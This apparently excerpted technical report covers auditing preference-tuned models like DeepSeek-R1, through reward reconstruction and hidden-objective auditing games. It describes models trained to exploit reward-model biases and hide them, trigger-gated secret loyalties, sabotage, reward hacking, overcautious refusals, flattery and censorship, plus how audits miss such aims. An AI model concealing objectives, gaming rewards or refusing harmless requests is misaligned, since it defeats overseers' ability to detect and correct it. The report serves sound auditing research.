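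An evaluator could make similar pairs for flattery and ask both DeepSeek-V3 and a group of people to choose between the versions. If DeepSeek-V3 chose the flattering version much more often than people did, its labels probably trained the reward model to favour flattery. If people chose it just as often, DeepSeek-R1's flattery would match human preferences, whether or not it was good for users. If neither preferred the flattering version but DeepSeek-R1 still flattered users, the evaluator would have reason to suspect the reward model or an earlier stage of training.

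Earlier training is a serious possibility. Murthy and colleagues also tuned eight models, using every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The starting model appeared to affect the final balance between informing and pleasing more than the dataset or the method did. But both starting models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, were already chat models, so the difference between them could partly come from their developers' preference tuning. The experiment also used only one reward model, so it can't show how much the choice of reward model matters.

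Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with the distilled models would help show whether its flattery came from the shared supervised examples or from the final stage. Even a clear difference wouldn't establish that the reward model had made a mistake, since the labels may have favoured flattery. To tell whether the flattery came from the reward model's mistake or from the labels, the evaluator would need the reward model's scores for plain and flattering answers and the labels for the same pairs.

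## Reconstruct the reward from the model's outputs

An evaluator without access to a reward model can try to build an approximate copy. The usual approach is to collect answers from a model before and after preference tuning, then train a new scoring model to rate the tuned model's answers higher. Researchers have tested three methods of this kind on models they tuned themselves, so they could compare the estimated reward with the true one. The methods work fairly well on small models with a single reward, although some of the headline figures make them look better than they are. None of the tests used a model like DeepSeek-R1.

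### Maximum-margin estimation

Joselowitz and colleagues look for a reward that puts as wide a gap as possible between good and bad text. The inputs are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a non-toxic answer $o^+$ from the tuned model and a toxic answer $o^-$ from the model before tuning. A frozen copy of the untuned model converts each answer into a list of numbers, $h(o)$. Training adjusts only a weight for each number and one constant:

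$$\hat R(o) = w^\top h(o) + b$$

The loss depends on the gap $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max(-x,\; -2x)$$

The loss is −1.5 when the non-toxic answer is 1.5 points ahead and 3, twice the gap, when it is 1.5 points behind. Training therefore pushes harder to correct a wrong order than to widen the gap in a right one. In the main experiments, the researchers raised the factor from 2 to 5 or 10 and required a minimum gap of the same size.

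The true reward came from a classifier that rates how toxic a text is. The researchers used it to tune two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained and tested the reward estimates on 2,000 comments, half of which people had labelled toxic and half non-toxic, and kept 500 for the test.

The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, while the main text gives 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. The error rates in the appendix imply lower accuracy on the test comments. Accuracy here means correctly classifying single comments as toxic or non-toxic, so guessing would score 50%.

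| Estimate | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M model | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| 70M model, ineffective tuning | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 410M model, ineffective tuning | 18.4% | 97.6% | 58.0% |

The first two rows are weak evidence that the method can recover a hidden reward. For those estimates, the researchers trained on the labelled comments, treating them as "perfect demonstrations" of what an ideally tuned model and an untuned one would write. The estimates therefore learned about toxicity from human labels. The 410M estimate was right and the true reward wrong on 14.6% of the test comments, whereas a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the true reward. The 410M estimate agreed with the true reward on 72.0% of comments, compared with 64.2% for the 70M estimate in the third row, which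 classified every comment as non-toxic.

The last two rows come from real tuning that had barely changed the models. The answers before and after tuning differed little, so the method had almost nothing to learn from.

A smaller experiment is a fairer test because it used a tuned model's own outputs. The researchers rewarded a 70M model for completing sentences with pleasant adjectives instead of toxic ones, until it chose a listed pleasant adjective 499 times out of 500. They then estimated the reward from its completions, and the ranking by estimated reward had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with the true ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

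In *Learning from Failures*, later work from the same group, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They prove that the added constraints leave fewer possible rewards. However, the smaller set need not contain the true reward, because a tuned model sometimes gives the worse answer by chance. In the three-answer example about cleaning products, if each model answers once, the tuned model's answer has the lower reward about 15% of the time. Even the true reward would rank those pairs "wrongly", so forcing the estimate to fit them could make it less accurate. Patel and colleagues do report that tuning a model with their estimates reduced toxicity more than tuning it with standard ones.

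### Contrastive reconstruction

Beigi and colleagues use a loss that allows for chance. For each prompt, they take one answer from the tuned model and four from the baseline, then train a scorer to pick out the tuned model's answer. The scorer gives answer *i* this probability of being the right one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\hat R(x, y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat R(x, y_j)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer that really came from the tuned model.

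In the cleaning-products example, suppose the scorer rates refusals at 0, advice to read the labels at 1 and full explanations at 2. A set of five answers contains two refusals, two pieces of advice and one full explanation. The scorer gives the full explanation a probability of 7.39/14.83, or about 50%. The loss is 0.70 if the tuned model wrote the full explanation and 2.70 if it wrote one of the refusals.

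The best possible scorer recovers the reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. If answer *i* came from the tuned model, the probability of seeing the whole set is the tuned model's probability of writing *i*, multiplied by the baseline's probabilities of writing the other four. Dividing by the baseline's probabilities of writing all five leaves only one ratio:

$$P(i) \propto \frac{\pi^*(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x)} \propto e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

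The second step assumes that training reached its optimum. The method needs only samples, so it could also work through an API that offers both models.

For the tests, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B against five known reward models. They used about 50,000 sets of answers and a scorer with 98 million parameters. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true rewards, how often the two rank a pair of answers in the same order, and the win rate, against the original tuned model, of a model retrained on the estimated rewards.

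| True reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Retrained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The abstract's correlation of 0.89 matches only the highest of the five rank correlations, but all five are high. About 90% of the answers in the top tenth by estimated reward were also in the top tenth by true reward. This overlap matters for finding reward hacking because answers that exploit the reward are likely to be among the highest-scoring.

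ArmoRM-8B, which combines several objectives into one score, gave the worst result in every column. One reward model isn't enough to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that the mixed rewards of DeepSeek-R1 may be hard to reconstruct.

### Breaking the estimate into features

An estimated reward model is another neural network, so its scores are no easier to interpret than the original's. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the scorer's internal numbers as a few active features from a large set. Because the scorer's last step is a weighted sum, its score for an answer becomes approximately a sum of contributions from those features:

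$$\hat R(x,y) \approx \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature *i* is active, $\omega_i$ is its fixed weight and *c* is a constant. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers collect the texts that activate it most and have GPT-4o summarise what those texts have in common.

They then look for features that contribute unusually much to examples of reward hacking. If $\bar H_i$ is the average contribution of a feature to those examples, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution to ordinary answers, they calculate

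$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flag features that raise the reward on the hacked examples and have an $H_i$ above 2. If refusal phrases add 0.9 points to the hacked examples and 0.1 to ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of 0.3, $H_i$ is about 2.7 and they flag the feature. Correct facts might add 1.2 points to the hacked examples and 1.1 to ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of 0.4. $H_i$ is then only 0.25, so they don't flag correct facts, even though these contribute more to the reward.

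For a model with a length bias, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, covering refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. When answers were scored by the total contribution of their flagged features, a randomly chosen hacked answer scored above a randomly chosen clean one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking.

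The researchers also retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features. Its refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless prompts and rose from 89.8% to 91.2% on harmful ones. This is better evidence that the features matter than GPT-4o's descriptions are, because reducing the reward for those features changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown is less useful for unexpected habits, because it needs about 100 to 500 known examples of hacking. Without examples, an evaluator can still read the features with the largest weights and judge which look suspicious.

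### A distribution over rewards

The maximum-margin and contrastive methods each return a single estimate of the reward, even when many others fit the data equally well. *Alignment Auditor* (Bou et al., ICLR 2026) instead estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards.

Like the maximum-margin method, theirs multiplies frozen text features $\phi(o)$ by a set of weights θ. It starts from a prior, a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight. It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how probable the observed pairs would be under each set of weights. An exact calculation of the updated distribution is impractical, so the method fits a simpler distribution *q* by maximising

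$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\Big[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\alpha\, \theta^\top (\phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-))\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here σ converts a number into a probability, α is a fixed scale and *p* is the prior. The first term favours weights that score the tuned model's answers higher. The second keeps *q* close to the prior unless the data justify moving away.

An evaluator can draw many rewards from this distribution and see whether they agree about a pair of answers. If every reward gives answer A a 50% chance of being preferred to answer B, the two are about equally good. If half the rewards give A a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, the average is still 50%, but the evaluator can't tell which answer the reward favours. More data could help in the second case but not in the first.

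Bou and colleagues tested the method on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly tuned against a known toxicity classifier. The models wrote continuations of only about 20 tokens. Larger models generally gave better results, and for the 8B model the estimated rewards of toxic and non-toxic texts differed by an average of 1.8 standard deviations.

The researchers also tried the method on a reward model for helpfulness. The estimated reward ranked the tuned model's answer above the baseline's in 72.5% of pairs for a 1B model and 72.9% for the 8B model. These figures are hard to judge without the true reward's rate on the same pairs, which would also be below 100% because a tuned model sometimes gives the worse answer. The estimated reward also depends only on the answer, not the prompt, which is probably a serious limit for helpfulness but a minor one for toxicity. For example,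 advice never to mix bleach and ammonia would get the same score whether the question was about cleaning products or tax.

The method processes the data in five rounds, with the distribution from each round becoming the prior for the next. The researchers measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the distribution's volume, which was −196 after one round and −897 after five. This drop is a total over all the weights. If there are 2,048 of them, the size of the 1B model's internal representation, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%. A narrower distribution is also not necessarily more accurate, since a model that ignores the prompt can become very confident about the wrong reward.

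The method flags texts for which the possible rewards disagree widely. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between this disagreement and a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula. The variance of the estimated reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is now the uncertainty of each weight. The researchers standardise the features so that the average training text is at zero, which means the variance grows automatically as a text gets further from that average. The flag is still a sensible warning that a prompt is unusual. To find out whether it also identifies wrong scores, an evaluator would need to compare error rates on flagged and unflagged pairs from a model with a known reward.

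### What retraining can confirm

All three groups also retrained the original baseline with their estimated reward instead of the true one. If the estimate captures what tuning changed, the retrained model should behave like the tuned one.

Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two models' answers. Only three of the five win rates in the table are within 2 percentage points of 50%, though they describe them all that way. The true reward, a useful second measure, averaged 2.15 for the baseline, 4.55 for the tuned model and 4.41 for the retrained one, so retraining recovered about 94% of the gain.

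They also report an average KL divergence of 0.024 between the retrained and tuned models, compared with only 0.046 between the baseline and the tuned model. If these were divergences over whole answers, Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, would imply that the baseline wins at least 35% of comparisons with the tuned model. It won 18.2%, so the figures are probably averages per token, and small values don't show that the models give nearly identical answers.

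The maximum-margin estimates gave mixed results. For the 70M Pythia model, tuning against the true reward reduced the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and tuning against the estimate reduced it to 6.2%. For the 410M model, tuning against the true reward reduced it only from 23.7% to 22.2%. Tuning against the estimate gave a similar 22.3%, but there was little improvement to reproduce.

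Retraining is most useful when it exposes a bad estimate. When Bou and colleagues retrained a model on the estimate from their first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". That estimate could separate many existing texts correctly, but it did not penalise nonsense, which neither the tuned model nor the baseline normally wrote. Estimates from later rounds led to coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward.

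However, a successful retraining run doesn't prove that the estimate is the reward the developer used. Suppose the true reward favours politeness, but every polite answer in the data also contains an apology. An estimate that rewards apologies could explain the data just as well and train a similar model. Beigi and colleagues accept this and aim only for a reward that explains how the behaviour changed.

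Retraining can't expose a wrong baseline either. If an evaluator uses the base model as the baseline, the reward estimate will include the effects of supervised fine-tuning, and retraining the base model on that estimate could still reproduce the finished model's behaviour.

Matching the tuned model's behaviour doesn't require a separate reward estimate. Beigi and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation to train the baseline to prefer the tuned model's answers to its own. The resulting model had a win rate of 49.6%, compared with an average of about 48% for the models retrained on estimated rewards. With an explicit estimate, however, an evaluator can examine the scores and break them down.

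### How the tests compare with DeepSeek-R1

The published tests are much easier than reconstructing the reward of a large commercial model.

| | Published tests | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 million to 8 billion | 671 billion |
| Model before tuning | Available | Dev3, not public |
| Rewards in the stage | One reward model or classifier | Two preference reward models, plus rewards for reasoning, format and language |
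| True reward for comparison | Available | Not released |
| Text to score | Often a comment or about 20 tokens | A full answer and, for safety, the reasoning before it |

Bou and colleagues found that larger models helped a lot with toxicity but only slightly with helpfulness. The toxicity results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how well the methods would work on a model 84 times larger with several rewards.

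The evidence also comes from few independent sources. The maximum-margin and Bayesian papers share several researchers at Imperial College London, and each team tested its own method. None of the three appears to have been independently replicated.

### Applying the contrastive method to an open-weight model

The contrastive method suits chat models best because its scorer reads both the prompt and the answer. An evaluator should first try it on Olmo 3, whose developers released the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning.

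1. Collect about 50,000 varied prompts, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the tests by Beigi and colleagues, the correlation with the true reward rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, then levelled off.
2. For each prompt, sample one answer from the checkpoint after preference tuning and four from the checkpoint before it. Use the same system prompt, temperature and length limit for both.
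3. Train the scorer on 80% of the prompts and test it on the rest. Guessing would pick the tuned model's answer 20% of the time.
4. Repeat the procedure with all five answers from the earlier checkpoint. If the scorer still does better than 20%, it is probably picking up an accidental difference in how the evaluator collected the answers.
5. Tune the earlier checkpoint against a public reward model and try to reconstruct that reward. The result shows how accurate the method is on models and answers of this size.
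6. Score pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as flattery, and retrain the earlier checkpoint on the estimated reward.

Evaluators can also check the reward estimate on Olmo 3, whose rate of agreeing with mistaken users more than doubled after preference tuning. A good estimate should usually score that kind of agreement higher than a polite correction. It should also favour the preferred answers in Olmo 3's public preference pairs more often than not.

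The same procedure would work much worse on DeepSeek-R1. Without Dev3, the evaluator would have to use a substitute such as the distilled 32B model. If DeepSeek-R1 got a chemical fact right and the smaller model got it wrong, the scorer could learn to reward correct chemistry, although the difference might be due entirely to model size.

A single obvious difference in style could also keep the scorer from learning about other differences. Suppose one heading format appears in almost all of DeepSeek-R1's answers and almost none of the substitute's. If the scorer gives that format 8 extra points, it picks the right answer out of five with a probability of about 99.9%. The loss is then almost zero, so further training teaches the scorer little about whether DeepSeek-R1 also flatters users. Near-perfect identification is therefore a warning sign. The evaluator could first convert all the answers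 to plain text to remove the formatting, but would have to remove each of the other obvious differences separately.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes a method that might make such differences easier to see. It uses a small set of features of each response to learn a reward that separates expert answers from a model's own. The method was designed for training, but an evaluator could use DeepSeek-R1's answers in place of the experts' and include features for length, headings, apologies and praise. The weights would be easy to read, and an obvious formatting habit would have its own weight. However, the method can find only features the evaluator has listed.

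Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as computer code, which people can inspect and run. They tested this on simulated robots, simple virtual worlds and phone apps, where a program can often define success. A short program is less likely to capture what makes a letter of condolence helpful.

Even with Dev3, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 would combine the effects of every reward in the final stage. Limiting the prompts to general questions might reduce the influence of the reasoning rewards, but training on mathematics can change how a model answers other questions.

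For a model like this, the estimate is most useful for suggesting what to test next. If the estimated reward gives an apology 0.8 extra points, for example, the evaluator can count needless apologies in DeepSeek-R1's answers, and that count doesn't depend on whether the estimate is correct.

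## Search for aims the developer has not stated

A reward model can favour the company's interests or a government's political line without the developer saying so, and it can have quirks that nobody noticed. The usual tests of helpfulness and harmlessness measure other things, so they are unlikely to reveal any of this. A model that favoured its maker's products could still write good code for Arena-Hard and refuse every dangerous request in HarmBench.

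Journalists found some of the best-known examples by asking models awkward questions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) cites press reports that DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers about Chinese politics, that xAI's Grok avoided or reframed material about people connected with the company, and that Meta's chatbot refused political questions. Such reports don't establish how often these models behave this way or whether other models do the same.

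### A game with a planted aim

Nobody has a full list of the aims in a commercial model, so nobody can tell what share of them an audit finds. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by giving a model an aim they already knew. They trained it to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal that it did so, then had four teams investigate it.

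The training had three stages. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later repeated them in a simpler form on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). The first stage trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. The second rewarded the model for acting on most of these biases, and the third taught it not to reveal them when questioned. The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, but the rebuilt model acted on those too. It had evidently learned to do what reward models like according to the documents, not just the specific behaviours it was rewarded for.

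*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the aim. This is encouraging for auditing in general but not for behaviour-only tests, because the teams had different kinds of access. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that read the model's internal activity could recover the aim, while direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

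Indirect prompts occasionally worked. Marks and colleagues obtained information about the biases in 1.2% of samples by having the model write the user's next message, and in 11.4% by having it write about the assistant in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues tried each technique 100 times on the rebuilt model and had almost no success. That result is consistent with a success rate of 1.2%, but a rate of 11.4% should have produced about 11 successes, so the rebuilt model probably conceals its aim better.

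In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later had an AI agent play the same game with a chat interface, tools for reading the model's internal activity and a way to search its training data. The agent found the aim in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Its success depended on the internal tools and the data search. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

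Anyone chatting with the model with the planted aim could have noticed and counted its film recommendations, but would have found it much harder to see that the recommendations, the decimal places and the unprompted population figures had a common cause. Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active during several of these habits and also when the model processed the invented documents. They didn't run a blind test, so they don't know whether that feature would have led an auditor to the aim. An auditor who saw only the model's answers might list its quirks without finding their cause, as the public did with OpenAI's goblins.

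### Success rates by level of access

*AuditBench* covers a much wider range of aims. It consists of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble aims a company or government might have, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, scepticism about AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it.

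The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Chat interface | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditor called Petri | Chat interface | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the model's answers begin | Control of the raw prompt | 51.6% |
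| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | Control of the raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | Control of the raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus altering internal activity to encourage honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Prompt variety therefore mattered at least as much as the type of access. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can use all of these techniques, but many commercial services don't let users control the raw prompt.

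These rates probably overstate how well an auditor would do on a real model, because they allow ten guesses. The auditor would have to work out which guess was right without an answer key.

Tools that use the weights did worse than the best prompting methods, partly because the investigator made poor use of their results. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool correctly identified features related to programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have made good use of the same evidence. However, in August 2026 Anthropic reported that three tools for reading internal activity that had all helped in earlier auditing games gave an AI predictor no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

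The investigator's success varied widely with how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker form of concealment training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger form. Preference tuning also teaches through answers rather than descriptions, so in that respect the models trained on conversations are probably the better guide to a real hidden reward.

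Concealment training is less realistic for an accidental quirk, because a developer can't train a model to deny a habit the developer hasn't noticed. Auditors do better when a model hasn't had this training. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and did not flag the two harmless ones. The test was small, with only five models, and sabotage is more conspicuous than a slight preference for one company's products.

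An aim that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only in conversations with users who expressed certain extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and almost never in similar ones. The researchers tried five prompting techniques, collecting 30 answers per model for each. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When they knew the name, the most successful technique worked 17% of the time on one model and 10% on the other two.

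Knowing what to look for also created false alarms. When Petri had both the name and the trigger, it got apparently loyal answers from the smallest trained model in 40% of audits, and from the same model before training in 70%. Swapping in other names was a better check. On the middle-sized model, the researchers' prompting techniques succeeded 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

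Access to the training data helped far more. A model that read samples of the data could pick out planted examples even when they were rare, though it made more mistakes the rarer they were. DeepSeek hasn't released its data, so outsiders can't run that check on DeepSeek-R1.

### Comparing a model with its competitors

An auditor of a commercial model has no planted aim to check against but can compare models from different companies. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 leading models in 111 scenarios and found behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse. These exercises mainly target misconduct that any developer would want to prevent, whereas Arbabi and Kerschbaum look for positions peculiar to one company on subjects that may have no agreed right answer.

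Their method starts with a target model, a set of baseline models from other developers, and a domain such as Chinese politics. A language model writes questions about the domain, and every model answers all of them. A separate program then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $e_i^{(j)}$ is the embedding of model *j*'s answer to question *i*, the model's deviation is

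$$D(M_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\text{cos-dist}\big(e_i^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\big)$$

*N* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of models. The cosine distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. *D* is therefore the average distance between a model's answers and the other models' answers.

The second measure uses a judge model, which scores each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored or slanted towards the provider. If $s_i^{(T)}$ is the target's score on question *i*, its deviation is

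$$D_T = \text{median}_i\Big(s_i^{(T)} - \text{median}_{k \neq T}\, s_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

If the target model scores 8 on a question and the baseline models have a median of 2, the deviation for that question is 6. The overall deviation is the median across all questions, which can hide a narrow aim. A model that censored 40 of 100 answers and otherwise matched the baselines would have an overall deviation of zero.

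Arbabi and Kerschbaum applied both measures to eight models, including two pairs that compare a company's own service with nominally the same model elsewhere: DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's service and on Amazon's, and Meta's chatbot and the open version of Llama 4. The last column shows how far the target's deviation exceeded the baselines' on a 10-point scale, according to two judge models.

| Questions about | Target | Target's *D* | Baselines' *D* | Excess judge score |
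|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 6 and 7 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1, Amazon's service | 0.0286 | 0.0318 | −0.5 and 0 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta | Meta's chatbot | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 2.75 and 2.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4, open version | 0.0303 | 0.0344 | 0 and 0 |

On both measures, DeepSeek's service stood out on China but not on the United States, and Meta's chatbot stood out on Meta. The differences between services are the most useful evidence about the reward. If the safety reward had caused the unusual answers about China, they should also have appeared on Amazon's service. DeepSeek's external filter, a system prompt or a different version of the model is a more likely explanation.

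That doesn't completely rule out a problem in the weights. The baselines for Amazon's version included DeepSeek's own service, whose high score raised their average. The other six baselines averaged about 0.027, slightly below the 0.0286 for Amazon's version. But Claude and Meta's chatbot scored almost the same as Amazon's version, and the judges also found nothing unusual, using medians that one outlier can hardly affect. A stronger reason for caution is NIST's finding that the later R1-0528 repeated many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese.

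Arbabi and Kerschbaum also fine-tuned a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from Claude and DeepSeek's service. The model's deviation rose as the share of DeepSeek's answers increased from 25% to 100%. The measures can therefore detect different amounts of this kind of evasiveness, but the experiment doesn't test them on subtler slants.

### What a deviation can show

An unusual answer doesn't prove that anyone intended it. A developer might have trained on different newspapers, or its labellers might have shared an opinion that nobody told them to reward. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say they measure relative deviation and don't try to establish intent or judge whether a company's choices are legitimate. They also argue that ordinary differences between models would show up in every domain, whereas DeepSeek-R1 stood out only on China.

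This argument rules out a generally unusual writing style as the explanation, but not an unusual set of sources about China. The comparison between services is more convincing because two copies of the same model should have learned from the same sources. But that comparison points to a decision about the service rather than a hidden aim in training.

This method cannot detect an aim that all the models share. If every company's reward favoured flattery, all the models would flatter users and none would deviate from the others. Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept this limit because they designed the method to find what is unique to one provider, and they don't assume that the baselines are unbiased.

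The choice of baselines can also create or hide a finding. Suppose the distance between two models' answers is 0 if they come from the same country and 0.1 if they come from different ones. If one model from the first country is compared with seven from the second, its average distance from the other models is 0.1, while theirs is about 0.014. With four models from each country, the average is about 0.057 for all eight and none stands out, although no model has changed its answers.

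Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their baselines are Western and that Eastern ones could have given different results. They recommend treating each model in turn as the target before relying on a set of baselines. On China and on Meta, only the expected model stood out. On the United States, where they expected no deviation, the embedding measure flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot. Neither judge confirmed this, so the researchers treat both as false positives caused by style and advise using embeddings only for initial screening.

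This check can find one model that differs from the rest, but not a slant that most of the set shares. Eight models with the same political slant would look consistent. The very small p-values also need care, because with enough questions even a trivial difference in style becomes statistically significant. Claude's p-value was about 0.00000004, for a difference that the researchers dismiss. The size of the gap is more informative. The gap for DeepSeek's service on China was more than five times Claude's on the United States, and both judges confirmed it.

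### Where to start with DeepSeek-R1

Auditors do much better with a specific suspicion, and DeepSeek's published standard for its external filter suggests several. For example, the standard bans explaining how to get around network restrictions. An evaluator could ask the downloaded DeepSeek-R1, the distilled 32B model and models from several countries 200 questions about getting around such restrictions and 200 equally technical questions about other aspects of networks. If only DeepSeek-R1 often refused the questions about restrictions, its safety labels may well have followed the filter's standard. The rule against predicting earthquakes would be a poor test, because any good model should decline to predict them.

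As in tests of harmlessness, the questions should resemble ordinary users' messages. Anthropic cautioned in 2026 that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined how well four models could tell evaluations from real use.

To test whether a model favours its developer, an evaluator can swap company names in a prompt, as Lamerton and Roger did with politicians. For example, the evaluator could ask DeepSeek's model to advise a customer with an invented complaint, which is against DeepSeek in one version and a competitor in the other. Because the facts are invented, real differences between the companies can't justify different advice, though the model may still draw on what it has learned about their reputations. The test compares the model's answers only with each other, so it could detect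 favouritism even if every other company's model also favoured its own developer.

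## What access to the reward model would add

DeepSeek could directly answer some questions that outsiders can now investigate only through DeepSeek-R1's behaviour. The table lists five things it could share about its reward models.

| What DeepSeek could share | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Whether the reward models usually agreed with careful people | How they scored the answers that came up in training |
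| Labelling guidelines | What DeepSeek meant by a safe answer | Whether the labels and the reward model followed the guidelines |
| Permission to query | Which of two given answers a reward model prefers | Preferences that nobody thinks to test |
| Weights and training data | Whether an odd preference came from the labels or from the reward model's own errors | How much that preference changed DeepSeek-R1 |
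| Training curve, with an independent measure of quality | Whether the score kept rising while quality fell | Which habit was responsible |

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. A developer could publish this figure with almost no effort, but its meaning depends on which pairs are used. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model only on pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 rated as fairly clearly different, so a test on held-out pairs from the same dataset would be easy. A more useful test would use pairs of answers that the policy wrote during training, with careful people judging which answer is better.

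Researchers can compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best reward model scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u.

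Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model with a higher benchmark score leads to a better chat model. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The results of reinforcement learning were less predictable. They trained copies of one Tülu 3 checkpoint against 17 reward models and averaged each copy's results on nine tests. The checkpoint scored 54.1 before this training.

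| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Tuned model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama, highest score of the 17 | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tülu 3, highest score of its group | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tülu 3, much lower score | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 38.0 |

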